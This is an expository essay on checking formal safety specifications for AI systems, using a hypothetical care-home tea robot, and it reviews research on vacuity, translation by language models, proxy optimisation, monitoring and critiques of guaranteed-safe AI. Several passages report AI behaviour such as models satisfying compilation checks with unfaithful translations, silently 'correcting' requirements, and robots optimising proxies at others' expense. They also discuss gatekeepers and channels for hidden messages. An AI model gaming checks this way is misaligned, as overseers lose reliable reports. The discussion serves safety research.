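The care home manager wants to know whether the tea robot meets a given specification and whether that specification matches the norm "don't harm anyone". A verifier can check the first but not the second, because the norm exists only in English and in people's heads. Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is correct. But engineers can find many wrong specifications before asking anyone to judge them.

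### Rules that nobody could follow

Suppose the manager's first draft requires the robot to serve every order within five minutes and never to serve tea above 50 °C. The kitchen makes each cup with boiling water after the order arrives. At the cooling rate in the earlier world model, the tea is still at 67 °C after five minutes, so the robot has to break one of the rules.

A simple consistency check passes if any trajectory satisfies both rules, and a day on which nobody orders tea does. A stricter check, for realisability, passes only if some robot could follow the rules whatever the residents do. The rules fail this check because no robot could follow both if somebody ordered tea.

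Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, checked the realisability of rules for a robot that helps people dress. They started with 146 requirements based on a list of hazards and rewrote them as 117 distinct rules in FRET, a NASA tool that translates a restricted form of English into temporal logic.

The stricter check finds the contradiction about tea only if the world model includes cooling. It also can't detect rules that are consistent but too weak. In the dressing project, "a high level of accuracy" in detecting possible collisions became a probability of at least 0.9, based on an expert's experience in the laboratory, so a robot could satisfy that rule and still miss one possible collision in ten.

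### Rules that hold for an empty reason

The manager extends the deadline to 15 minutes and adds a speed limit:

G( near ⇒ speed ≤ 0.3 ),

where "near" means that a resident is within a metre. A robot that never leaves the kitchen satisfies this rule. According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), Beatty and Bryant described the problem in 1994 and called it antecedent failure. To test for it, an engineer replaces "speed ≤ 0.3" with "false". The altered rule means that the robot is never near anyone. If that also holds in the model, the speed limit made no difference, and the robot satisfied the original rule vacuously.

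Some formulas are empty for every possible system. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people who knew temporal logic to formalise a sentence about a car. At some time in the first 30 seconds, its speed v should go above 100 and stay there for 20 seconds. One person wrote

F[0,30]( v > 100 ⇒ G[0,20] v > 100 ).

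No car can violate this. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication is true at that moment because its condition is false. Otherwise, the car stays above 100 for the first 20 seconds, and the implication is true at the start. The arrow should have been an "and". Dokhanchi and colleagues wrote software that detects such formulas, along with impossible ones and redundant parts, before anyone builds the system. The software can then search test runs for rules that held vacuously.

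Vacuity checks are standard in commercial verification tools, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), but the hand-written tests that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task have no equivalent. A vacuity warning doesn't always mean that the rule is wrong. "Stop when the fire alarm sounds" holds vacuously if the alarm never sounded during the tests, and the remedy is to add a test in which it does. The check also misses rules that take effect during the tests but are wrong, such as a speed limit of 3 metres per second when somebody meant 0.3.

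### Altering the records and the rules

Some residents have trouble swallowing and need thickened tea. The manager writes a rule that the robot gives thickened tea only to people who need it:

G( thickened(r) ⇒ needs(r) ), for every resident r.

An engineer takes the record of a correct delivery and changes it so that a woman who needs thickened tea gets ordinary tea. The changed record still satisfies the rule, although she could choke. If the rule uses "if and only if" instead of "⇒" and applies to every cup served, the changed record violates it.

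Lahiri describes the same mistake in a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements common to two lists. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but automated tests with altered outputs showed that an empty result satisfies it. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts all correct examples, and measures its completeness by the share of altered examples it rejects.

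The engineer can also alter the rule instead of the records. If changing the limit from 50 °C to 60 °C doesn't change the verdict on any test delivery, the tests include no tea between those temperatures and wouldn't expose a mistyped limit. Both methods depend on alterations that resemble real mistakes. If the records don't include what the robot says to people, no alteration will show that the rules allow it to say cruel things.

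### Searching for bad behaviour that passes

A more aggressive check is to have an AI system look for loopholes. Dalrymple's 2022 plan, which he posted as davidad, includes AI services called elicitors that would help people express their wishes formally. Some elicitors would search for trajectories that satisfy the current rules but people would probably strongly disapprove of.

Suppose the manager defines "served" as "the cup is within 30 centimetres of the resident's hand". A search might find a case where a robot holds a cup beside a sleeping woman for one second, counts her order as served and drives away. The manager can see what is wrong without reading a formula, and can then correct the definition.

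Dalrymple also wants to search for trajectories that the world model permits but people would find very surprising, such as tea that cools in ten seconds. This would distinguish mistakes about what is good from mistakes about what is possible.

The search needs a way to predict disapproval, and a learned predictor makes errors, just as a person detector does. The search also can't find anything the world model leaves out, so if the model doesn't include faces or speech, the search won't find a trajectory in which the robot humiliates someone.

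### Asking the people affected

Residents and carers know things that no engineer would think to include in a search, such as that one woman hates being served in front of visitors. But their time is limited, so it matters which questions they are asked. Chakraborty and colleagues spent about ten hours with an expert on robot-assisted dressing to clarify requirements, or about four minutes for each of the original 146. The people the robot would dress might have answered differently.

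One way to choose questions for the user is to compare several versions of a program. In TiCoder, a system Lahiri describes, a language model writes the versions, and the software finds inputs for which they give different results. It then asks the user whether a proposed result is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, using TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

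The same method would work for "Don't hand her the cup if her hands shake". One candidate formula forbids a handover while her hands are shaking, and another forbids it for the rest of the day. Both forbid a handover during a tremor, so asking about that case wouldn't distinguish them. They disagree about a resident whose hands shook at breakfast but are steady at lunch. The engineer could show an animation of that scene and ask whether the robot should hand over the cup. The answer would eliminate one of the formulas.

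This method doesn't reveal mistakes that all the candidates share. Residents may not foresee rare accidents any better than engineers do, and some with advanced dementia can't take part.

### Drafts by language models

Language models can write the candidates. In 2023, researchers still built special systems for this. Chen, Gandhi and colleagues trained a model on 28,000 pairs of sentences and formulas in *NL2TL* (2023). They hid the subject matter of each sentence so that the model would learn only the logical structure. *nl2spec* (2023) split each translation into fragments, so a user could correct one without rewriting the whole formula.

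General-purpose models can now translate written requirements into linear temporal logic after seeing a couple of examples. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on fifteen requirements from real software documents. Each model translated each requirement five times, and the researchers checked all 450 formulas by hand. On the first try, GPT-5.2 was right 83% of the time and GPT-5 mini 63%.

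Requirements with a clear condition and response were easy, even long ones, while permissions with exceptions were hard. The models did worst on a requirement that allowed operators to override a system manually except in two special conditions. Only 17% of the formulas for it were correct. A typical wrong one required that the override be available whenever neither condition held, but didn't forbid it when one did. For the tea robot, "Residents may take their cup from the tray unless it's hot" would become

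G( not hot ⇒ may_take ).

A robot that lets people grab boiling tea satisfies this formula.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested translation into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, on 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced code that compiled, meaning that Lean accepted it as well formed, for 87.2% of the statements. Two AI judges accepted the translation as having the right meaning for only 57.7% of the statements. Human reviewers confirmed real errors in 54 of the 67 translations that compiled but were rejected by the judges.

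Newer models do far better. In one attempt, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each wrote translations that compiled for about 95% of the statements, and the judge, GPT-5.2, accepted 83% for each model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 rejected translations and found translation errors in only 4. Most of the other rejections were mistakes by the judge. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, so the full error rate is unknown, but checking translations now seems to be a bigger problem than writing them.

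Zhang and colleagues' formula shows why. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 30 of 100 translations are bad, it correctly rejects 27 and wrongly rejects 7, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 1 in 100 is bad, it correctly rejects 0.9 on average and wrongly rejects 9.9, so about one rejection in twelve is correct. An engineer who has dismissed eleven mistaken rejections of the tea robot's rules may well dismiss the correct one too.

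### Valid but unfaithful

A proof checker tests whether a formula follows the rules of its language, not whether it matches what the writer meant. One of the textbook statements was that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The author meant invertible matrices, but the translation also allowed others, and it compiled even though it was false. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so a set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the translation but doesn't contain the identity.

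*FaithformBench* (2026) calls this error induction, where a true statement becomes false in translation. In silent correction, a false statement becomes true, and in semantic drift, the meaning changes in some other way. Silent correction would be a problem in the care home. If a model changed the manager's impossible five-minute deadline to 15 minutes without flagging the change, the manager would keep promising tea in five minutes.

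Engineers have several ways to expose an unfaithful formula:

- In back-translation, a second model that hasn't seen the original turns the formula back into English. The rule about hot cups becomes "Whenever the cup isn't hot, the resident may take it", and an attentive reader might notice that it doesn't cover hot cups.
- In a test, the engineer writes down a trajectory with the verdict it should get. A resident takes a cup at 80 °C, the norm forbids this and the formula doesn't.
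- Comparing candidates works even when nobody has thought of the right test. If one draft forbids taking hot cups and another doesn't, software can find the cup at 80 °C by itself.

The check has to compare the meaning of specifications, not their wording. In Newcomb and Ochoa's study, GPT-5.2 was the most accurate model but also the least consistent, partly because it wrote the same rule in several equivalent ways. Zhang and colleagues used Lean to prove that the translations in each of nine pairs were equivalent, even though the judge had graded them differently.

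### Should people have to read formulas?

The British programme Safeguarded AI funds tools for this work. Ammann describes authoring tools for moving between informal intentions and formal models, elicitation tools for gathering knowledge that is unspoken or spread over several people, and auditing tools for finding edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The software company HASH leads this part of the programme and is exploring how people and AI agents can do this work together, using a tool called Brunch. Neither Ammann nor HASH reports measurements of how well the tools work.

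An objection raised in the discussion of Dalrymple's plan, which applies to the whole approach, is that people are bad at evaluating formal statements, even ones only a few hundred lines long. On this view, people have to rely on informal judgement to trust a specification, so they could apply that judgement directly to the system's plans instead.

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can tell what a formal specification allows. Its 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, read temporal logic rules for a robot team playing capture the flag and judged whether every plan that satisfied the rules would win. They were right 45% of the time. Half of the rules were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve the rules, which made them especially bad at spotting the ones that could lead to defeat. Presenting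 the rules as indented English or as a decision tree made no measurable difference. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but participants who had it tended to be overconfident.

davidad replies that informal judgement is also unreliable. People disagree with one another and with themselves, and they judge equivalent situations differently. He wants only a conservative property, as in the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, not a formula for everything people value. Laws have worked like this, he argues, by drawing increasingly formal lines around what is definitely bad. He also points to Google's code, in which at least three people have reviewed every one of several billion lines. He hopes that the best formal descriptions will turn out to be short, and he would let AI assistants help reviewers but not replace their understanding.

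Both analogies are weaker than they look. Judges can interpret a badly worded law, but a verifier applies a formula exactly as written. Google's code runs every day, so users find many of the mistakes that reviewers miss, whereas a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe may not get a real test until one happens. A better answer to the objection is to have people judge individual scenes, as the developers who used TiCoder judged individual results, and have software use their answers to choose a formula. A verifier can then apply the formula to far more trajectories than anyone could watch. The results from Siu and colleagues count against asking residents to approve formulas, but residents could still be asked about scenes.

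### What happens to the things a rule leaves out

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A specification can pass every check on ordinary behaviour and still fail when a planner looks for extraordinary behaviour that satisfies it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of this for objectives that omit something people care about. They make these assumptions:

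- L numbers, called attributes, describe everything people care about, and each has a minimum.
- People's true utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute.
- The robot maximises a continuous proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.

Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that was included.

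Suppose the care home values prompt service, x, and friendly company, y. The true utility is x + y, but the robot maximises only x. Neither x nor y can fall below 0, and the limit on resources is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, a constraint Neth uses in *Against Proxy Optimization*.

| Stage | Prompt service | Company | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| The robot uses all spare resources | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
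| It spends less time on company | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Less still | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| None | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The residents benefit at first, so a short trial would make the objective look good. The decline begins only when the robot has to take resources from something the objective omits.

The second theorem assumes that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set when we ignore the minimums. Under this assumption, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. For example, if company could fall to −5, meaning that the robot makes people miserable, service would rise only to 4.32 and utility would fall to −0.68.

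Neth objects that this doesn't show that optimisation always makes things worse. If the home starts with 2 of each, it ends with 4.25 instead of 4. The condition also excludes utility functions with a lowest possible value, where the same failure can occur. He proposes a simpler condition, which is that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they started. The condition is plausible for a care home, where no speed of service would make up for a complete lack of company.

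Even a slightly wrong reward can produce behavior the designer didn't want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for an agent that gets a small reward for reaching a useful intermediate stage. Suppose the tea robot earns 20 points for serving a pot, after which it needs an hour to wash up and brew another, and 1 point for each minute that a fresh pot stands ready. Keeping the pot for that hour earns 60 points and serving it earns only 20, so the robot never serves it.

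Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifications that a robot can satisfy completely, which reduces this pressure but doesn't always remove it. For example, a robot that serves as many cups as it can while keeping scalds below a limit is still maximising cups. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping the omitted attributes constant, as impact measures are meant to do, or having people update the objective regularly. They prove that updates can guarantee improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

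Recent models can also satisfy the literal requirements of a task without doing what was meant. When Zhang and colleagues let GPT-5.2 see Lean's error messages and revise its translations, the share that compiled rose from 24% to 89%, while the share that the judges accepted as faithful rose from 20% to 56%. The number that compiled but were judged unfaithful rose from 9 to 76. Averaged over all combinations of tools, nearly half of the extra translations that compiled were unfaithful. With error messages available, the judges accepted 83% of translations that took one or two steps, but only 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements probably need more steps, so the pressure to compile may explain only part of that drop.

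### Watching the assumptions

The checks described so far happen before the robot starts work, but its surroundings can change afterwards. Ammann therefore includes run-time monitoring, which compares new observations with the mathematical model and raises an alarm if they don't fit. Watching for violations of the rules is a separate task, which engineers can partly automate. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) explains that FRET can translate its requirements into monitoring software, and *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) applies the method to robots.

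For example, the proof that cool tea stays cool fails if someone tops up the cup with hot tea. If the thermometer reads 50 °C and then 70 °C a minute later, either someone has added hot tea or the thermometer is broken. In either case, the robot can keep the cup and call a carer, even if it hasn't broken any rule yet.

Assumptions about probabilities take longer to check. If the model allows for a resident lunging at the cup in at most 1 of 1,000 deliveries, and the monitor counts five lunges in the first 1,000, the assumption is probably wrong. If lunges were independent and happened at the permitted rate, the chance of seeing five or more would be about 0.4%. But if the tray is supposed to slip once in 10,000 deliveries and actually slips twice, the expected difference after 10,000 deliveries, or 200 days, is one slip, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

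The engineer also has to specify a safe response to an alarm and check it like any other behaviour, because stopping at once could leave a hot tray at the height of a toddler's face. A monitor can test only assumptions that someone has expressed in terms of its sensors. If residents start leaving their tea because they dislike being served by a machine, every reading may still match the model, and carers will find out only if they ask.

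## Harms that resist specification

The tea robot could stay within every limit on force and temperature and still give a resident eczema if the rubber on its gripper contains a chemical she becomes allergic to. An engineer can't measure that danger with a thermometer or a force sensor, because it depends on how the chemical reacts with her skin and immune system.

### From a molecule to a rash

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that perfect physics doesn't settle whether a molecule is toxic. Paracetamol, for example, obeys the same physical laws in a cat as in a person, but a dose that relieves a person's headache can kill a cat because cats make very little of an enzyme that people use to clear the drug.

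Toxicologists therefore collect facts about cells and arrange them in what they call an adverse outcome pathway. It starts with a chemical acting on some molecule in the body, continues through a series of key events in cells and tissues, and ends in a disease or injury. For skin allergies, the key events are:

1. The chemical enters the skin and bonds with proteins there.
2. Skin cells send out signals of inflammation and switch on protective genes.
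3. Dendritic cells, which carry samples of foreign material to the immune system, become active and move to the lymph nodes.
4. T cells that recognise the altered proteins multiply.

The next contact with the chemical can then set off a rash.

Laboratories can test for each of the first three events without animals. In one test, they leave the chemical with two short protein fragments for 24 hours, and the result is positive if the average loss of the two fragments exceeds 6.38%. Researchers fitted that cut-off to substances whose effects they already knew, much as Henriques fitted the constants for burns.

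In 2021, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose test methods regulators in most industrial countries accept, adopted a rule called "two out of three" in its Guideline 497. The laboratory tests for two of the three events. If the results agree, the laboratory accepts them, and if they don't, it uses the test for the third event to decide. Results close to a cut-off can make the outcome inconclusive.

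When checked against records of human reactions, the rule correctly identified 89% of the substances that cause allergies and 88% of those that don't. The older test on mice correctly identified 94% of the substances that cause allergies but only 22% of those that don't. The records cover fewer than 100 substances, so these rates are rough.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 rubber additives cause allergies. The newer rule, "two out of three", would clear 726 additives, of which 22, or 3%, cause allergies. The mouse test would miss only 12, but it would clear so few additives that those 12 would make up 6% of the cleared ones. A manufacturer who picks a cleared additive for the gripper is therefore less likely to pick one that causes allergies under the newer rule.

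This is a usable specification for one kind of harm, and it took decades of research on one organ. A clean result doesn't show whether the rubber damages the liver. For many other diseases, toxicologists don't yet have a pathway that regulators accept in place of animal tests.

### Dickson's case against guarantees

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems* that the only sure way to control advanced AI was to build machines that provably meet human requirements. In 2024, Andrew Dickson published a detailed critique of their proposal and of the framework by Dalrymple and colleagues. He argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody will be able to turn the relevant parts of the world into such a system any time soon.

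One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk. The proof didn't cover the other risks, such as a defective transistor in the computer that ran the software.

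Bodies are much harder to model than landers. In 2022, researchers simulated a very simple cell, made of two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated, and Dickson thinks that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body over several years. The simulation would also need to start from accurate data. A map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain at that resolution would take up 1.4 million petabytes.

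Dickson adds that a buyer can't easily tell whether the physical machine matches the one the proof describes. Someone would have to keep inspecting its circuits for defects and hidden back doors.

These are good arguments against exact prediction, but a safety rule rarely needs it. For example, the OECD's rule for allergies uses two or three laboratory tests and doesn't simulate the immune system. Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, argues more generally in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a sound abstraction can be right without being exact and without complete data about the starting conditions.

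The same disagreement came up over companies and machines that make DNA to order. Dickson argues that no model can determine which sequences would harm people. Ammann would refuse every sequence with certain warning signs, even though this would also block some helpful gene therapies. Omohundro proposes a simpler rule, that the machine should make only sequences a biosafety board has approved. An engineer can prove that a machine follows such a list without defining harm, because the board has already made that judgement.

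Dickson also doubts that probabilistic guarantees would help. A machine that makes a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time isn't acceptable, and he suspects that proving even a weak bound would take nearly as much modelling as proving a strong one. But the FAA's limit of one catastrophe in a billion flight hours is also a probability, and aircraft manufacturers meet it without simulating the atmosphere molecule by molecule.

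He was too sceptical about how much AI would help. He accepted that AI would get better at finding proofs, but expected it to make a major difference to modelling and specification only once it was superintelligent. Two years later, general-purpose models translate most textbook statements into formal language on the first attempt.

### Damage to systems nobody has modelled

A critic's example of a database with an unknown bug is hard to answer, even though harms should be easier to specify in software than in biology because a program's behaviour is in principle fully knowable. Suppose the tea robot orders tea bags from a wholesaler's website, and an order for exactly 64 boxes crashes the wholesaler's database. A hospital that uses the same wholesaler then misses a delivery of dressings.

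Let p be the robot's ordering program and W a set of other systems. "The program orders what the care home needs" is a statement about p alone, and engineers know how to prove such statements. "The program is harmless" is a statement about p and everything else:

for every system w in W, p does not damage w.

If W contains every system that could exist, the statement is false for any program that sends a message, because W includes a server that erases its records when it receives that message. Only a program that affects nothing would pass. If W contains only systems that do exist, the statement may be true, but a proof would need to include their code and undiscovered bugs.

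Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark never proposed to prove arbitrary properties of arbitrary systems. Critics often bring up the halting problem, which is that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. He answers that engineers don't have to verify every program, because they can design the ones they use so that stated properties are provable. For instance, if nobody can predict how long a search will take, the designer gives it a time limit and a safe action to take when time runs out.

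In the tea bag example, the robot's engineer could prove that the program sends only orders in the published format, for at most 100 boxes. The wholesaler could prove that its database handles every such order. Together, the two proofs rule out the crash, and neither company needs to see the other's code. If only the robot's engineer provides a proof, an order for 64 boxes still crashes the database. The hospital is then still without dressings, even though the care home is blameless, like a self-driving car that kept the required distance.

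Omohundro's reply is therefore mainly a plan to rebuild the world's software and hardware so that such proofs can be combined. He expects the transition to be very hard. Until it is complete, a program that meets its own specification can still damage old systems that don't meet theirs.

He also appeals to Gödel's completeness theorem, by which every statement true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. He concludes that any system that is really safe can be proved safe. But the theorem covers only what follows from the axioms. If they don't describe the wholesaler's database, there may be no proof that the orders are harmless, even if none would ever do damage.

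Omohundro gives an example of a harm that comes from physical details a model leaves out. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same memory cells over and over until bits flip in neighbouring cells. Someone who models the chip as pure ones and zeros would conclude that this can't happen. Omohundro wants chip designers to model the electronics as well, and to prove that the ones and zeros behave as intended.

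Design rules that engineers trust today may not be strict enough for this purpose. A critic of Omohundro's bridge example replied that he could deliberately design a bridge that follows every rule and still collapses. The rules work because the people who apply them want the bridge to stand, so they would be subject to Goodhart's law if a powerful optimiser with another aim applied them.

### Assumptions in every approach

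Ammann's broadest answer to the critics is that every AI safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. Developers who test a chatbot, for example, assume that its users will resemble the testers. A formal world model puts such assumptions in writing, where other people can challenge them. She doesn't claim that her approach is certain to succeed or that it deals with every risk from AI.

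The reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the assumptions behind a formal guarantee are any more likely to be true. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that reality is partly unknown and that even a small language model is far too large for verification tools. Omohundro avoids the size problem by checking what the model proposes instead of the model itself, but the unknown parts of reality remain a problem either way.

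In a comment on Ammann's article, Hatfield-Dodds calls run-time monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Monitoring and a guarantee are compatible if the guarantee is conditional ("if the model is right, the robot is safe"), because the monitor checks whether the model is right. His objection does count against the word "guaranteed", which many people will take to mean that the robot is safe unconditionally.

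Ammann also describes a design that needs fewer assumptions. A robot has a capable main controller and a simple backup controller, which for the tea robot might slow down gently and lower the tray. At each step, the verifier only has to prove that the backup could still bring the robot to a safe state from wherever the next couple of steps might lead, not that the main controller will be safe for the whole delivery. If the verifier can't prove this, the backup takes over. An engineer then has to predict about a second ahead instead of ten minutes.

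This works for harms that build up through states the robot can recover from, such as a cup starting to tip, but it wouldn't help with a harm that is complete as soon as the robot acts.

### Advice and the listener's life

The tea robot also talks to residents, so the manager adds a rule: "Never give harmful advice." In a hot week, "Drink plenty" is good advice for most people, but it can put someone with heart failure in hospital. To apply the rule, the robot would need the resident's diagnosis and the amount she has drunk today. It would also have to predict whether she will ignore the advice, follow it or overdo it, and what she would do if it said nothing.

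When engineers are this uncertain about a physical process, they use a conservative model that covers every possibility, but that doesn't work here. If the model allows for both listeners with heart failure and listeners who are dehydrated, then "drink more" and "drink less" might each harm someone, and saying nothing leaves the dehydrated listeners in danger. A rule against any risk of harm, including harm through inaction, would forbid giving either piece of advice and also forbid staying silent.

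The developer of an internet chatbot knows even less about its listeners. Dickson points out that the developer can't predict whether a reply will end up in a political speech, on social media or in a stranger's inbox, and so can't tell whose mind to model. Whether a statement is false doesn't depend on where it appears, but a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

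Ammann doesn't think her approach is promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. She thinks it suits fields that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It is less suitable where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do, unless their actions average out over a large group.

But she does hope to contain AI systems that are clever enough to manipulate people, and a reader asked how anyone could build a conservative model of human psychology. One of her proposals avoids the need for such a model. The AI system has to prove that its answer is the only correct one. Suppose the tea robot's planner must find the shortest route and, if several are equally short, the one that comes first in alphabetical order. The planner can then only give that answer or decline to answer, so its choice conveys at most one bit, which leaves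 no room for a hidden message.

The same reader asked what share of economically valuable work consists of such tasks. Route planning qualifies, but talking to a resident whose husband has just died does not, because there is no single correct thing to say.

For advice, a narrower rule is more realistic. The robot could be allowed to repeat the fluid target in a resident's care plan but required to refer every other medical question to a nurse. An engineer can test this by comparing what the robot says with the plan. Like the list of approved DNA sequences, this rule relies on someone else having already decided what is harmful, in this case the doctor who wrote the plan.

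### Borderline cases

Even if the robot knew everything about a resident's life, some cases would remain unclear. If it teases her about her bad luck at bingo, one joke is friendly and the thirtieth in a day is cruel, but nobody could say exactly which joke made the teasing cruel. "Harm" is vague in this sense, but a formula has to set an exact limit.

To prevent scalds, an engineer can set a cautious limit of 50 °C, and the only drawback for residents is cooler tea. It is less clear what a cautious limit on jokes would be, because a robot that never jokes may make a lonely woman feel treated like an object. A limit of five jokes a day would be easy to verify, but five could be far too many for her and too few for her neighbour.

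Vagueness is different from disagreement about a baseline, although the two often appear together. On the comparative account, amputating a leg to save a patient's life is not a borderline case of harm, though it may look like one, because it benefits her compared with death and harms her compared with a treatment that would have saved the leg.

### A theorem about complete specifications

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, goes further and claims to prove that no specification can capture harm completely. Let O be the true verdict on a situation, harmful or not, and R the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) is the uncertainty about the verdict, in bits, before anyone consults the specification, and the mutual information I(O; R) is the part that the specification removes. The theorem states that

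I(O; R) < H(O),

so some uncertainty always remains.

Harm is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks. A complete specification would determine every verdict, so no such information would exist. The specification therefore can't be complete.

The theorem depends on what "external" means. The difference H(O) − I(O; R) is by definition the uncertainty that remains after someone consults the specification. If "external" means that harm contains information the specification lacks, the theorem assumes its own conclusion, which is that this difference is above zero. If "external" only meant that somebody outside the system decides what harm is, the theorem would be false, because the care home's board could define harm as tea above 50 °C touching skin, and an engineer could copy that definition into the specification without losing anything.

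*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) derives the result partly from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data can't add information to it. But the inequality only shows that the mutual information I(O; R) can't exceed the entropy H(O), so the two could be equal.

The premise may still be true of harm in the ordinary sense. Young's best example is a hospital that can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with a severe injury. Doctors could agree on every medical fact and still disagree about which choice does less harm. The theorem doesn't add to the evidence from examples like this.

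If the premise is true, a specification can be incomplete and still prevent all harm, as long as all its mistakes are on the cautious side. Young proposes judging systems by the ratio I(O; R) / H(O) and calls systems with a lower ratio more dangerous. The table applies this ratio to three rules in an invented setting where 10% of possible actions are harmful.

| Rule | Harmful actions it allows | Harmless actions it forbids | Ratio |
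|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids every harmful action and some harmless ones | None | 20% of all actions | 0.41 |
| Forbids nine tenths of the harmful actions and nothing else | 1% of all actions | None | 0.83 |
| Forbids every harmless action and allows every harmful one | 10% of all actions | 90% of all actions | 1 |

Mutual information measures how much a specification reveals about harm, but safety depends on which mistakes the specification makes. The ratio is lowest for the only rule that prevents all harm and highest for the worst possible rule, because someone who knows that rule's verdicts can work out the truth by reversing them.

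Young also conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment if a concept such as "harm" has several meanings. This overlooks that if "harm" might mean injury, distress or financial loss, a rule that forbids all three is safe whichever meaning is right. Such a rule fails where every available action is harmful under some meaning, as in the hospital or with advice about drinking, but a robot arm can usually stand still without causing harm.

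The argument therefore applies to level 7 of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, a complete encoding of everything humans might want. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis requires much less, and the theorem is not evidence against it.

### The difficulty of interpreting rules

According to the same overview, Young's second claim is that even with a perfect specification, checking that an AI system complies with the specification's meaning would be computationally infeasible in edge cases. The proof in Young (2025), *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, covers a narrower problem.

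Young considers a set of rules with n ambiguous terms, each with two possible meanings, and constraints on which meanings can go together. He proves that deciding whether any choice of meanings satisfies all the constraints is NP-complete, by showing that any instance of 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, can take this form. Each true-or-false variable becomes a term with two meanings, and each logical clause becomes a constraint. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve every instance quickly as n grows.

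Young illustrates the problem with an AI system that should be helpful, honest and protective of privacy. "Helpful" means either giving users what they request or serving their best interests. "Honest" means either avoiding falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions. "Privacy" means either not sharing data or not recording conversations. There are two constraints:

- If "helpful" means giving users what they request, "privacy" can't mean not recording conversations.
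- If "honest" means correcting misconceptions, "helpful" has to mean serving users' best interests.

Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints. Each constraint links only two terms, and computer scientists have fast algorithms for all problems of that kind, however many terms there are. The problems become hard only when constraints can link three or more terms in arbitrary ways.

The result is also about the worst case. A particular set of rules may be small or have a simple structure, so a system that answers quickly could still have verified its interpretation completely, contrary to what Young suggests. For example, 30 ambiguous terms give about a billion combinations, which an ordinary computer could check one by one in minutes.

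The hard problem is finding a consistent interpretation, which is different from checking compliance. Young's proof relies on the fact that a program can check a given interpretation quickly by going through the constraints. If the manager has fixed what "hot" and "served" mean, there is no interpretation left to search for. Proving that the robot obeys the rules may still be hard, but that difficulty comes from the robot and the world model.

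Young recommends that people who write rules keep them separate from one another where they can, or arrange them so that each settled meaning leads to the next. Then a computer can work through them without a search. Young also recommends that a system check whether all consistent interpretations agree on the terms that matter for safety. In the example they don't agree on what "helpful" means, so the system should stop and ask a person. Young conjectures that this check is harder still and is DP-complete, like deciding actual causation in the definition of harm by Beckers and colleagues.

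For robots, Young recommends hardware that limits speed, force and reach regardless of what the software does, much as a circuit breaker trips at a certain current. These limits are themselves a partial, conservative specification, and engineers have used them on robot arms for years.

### The British programme changes course

The largest public attempt to put guaranteed safety into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. According to its first thesis, published in early 2024 under Dalrymple's direction, the programme aimed to show that leading AI systems could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper, which checks each action before it takes effect.

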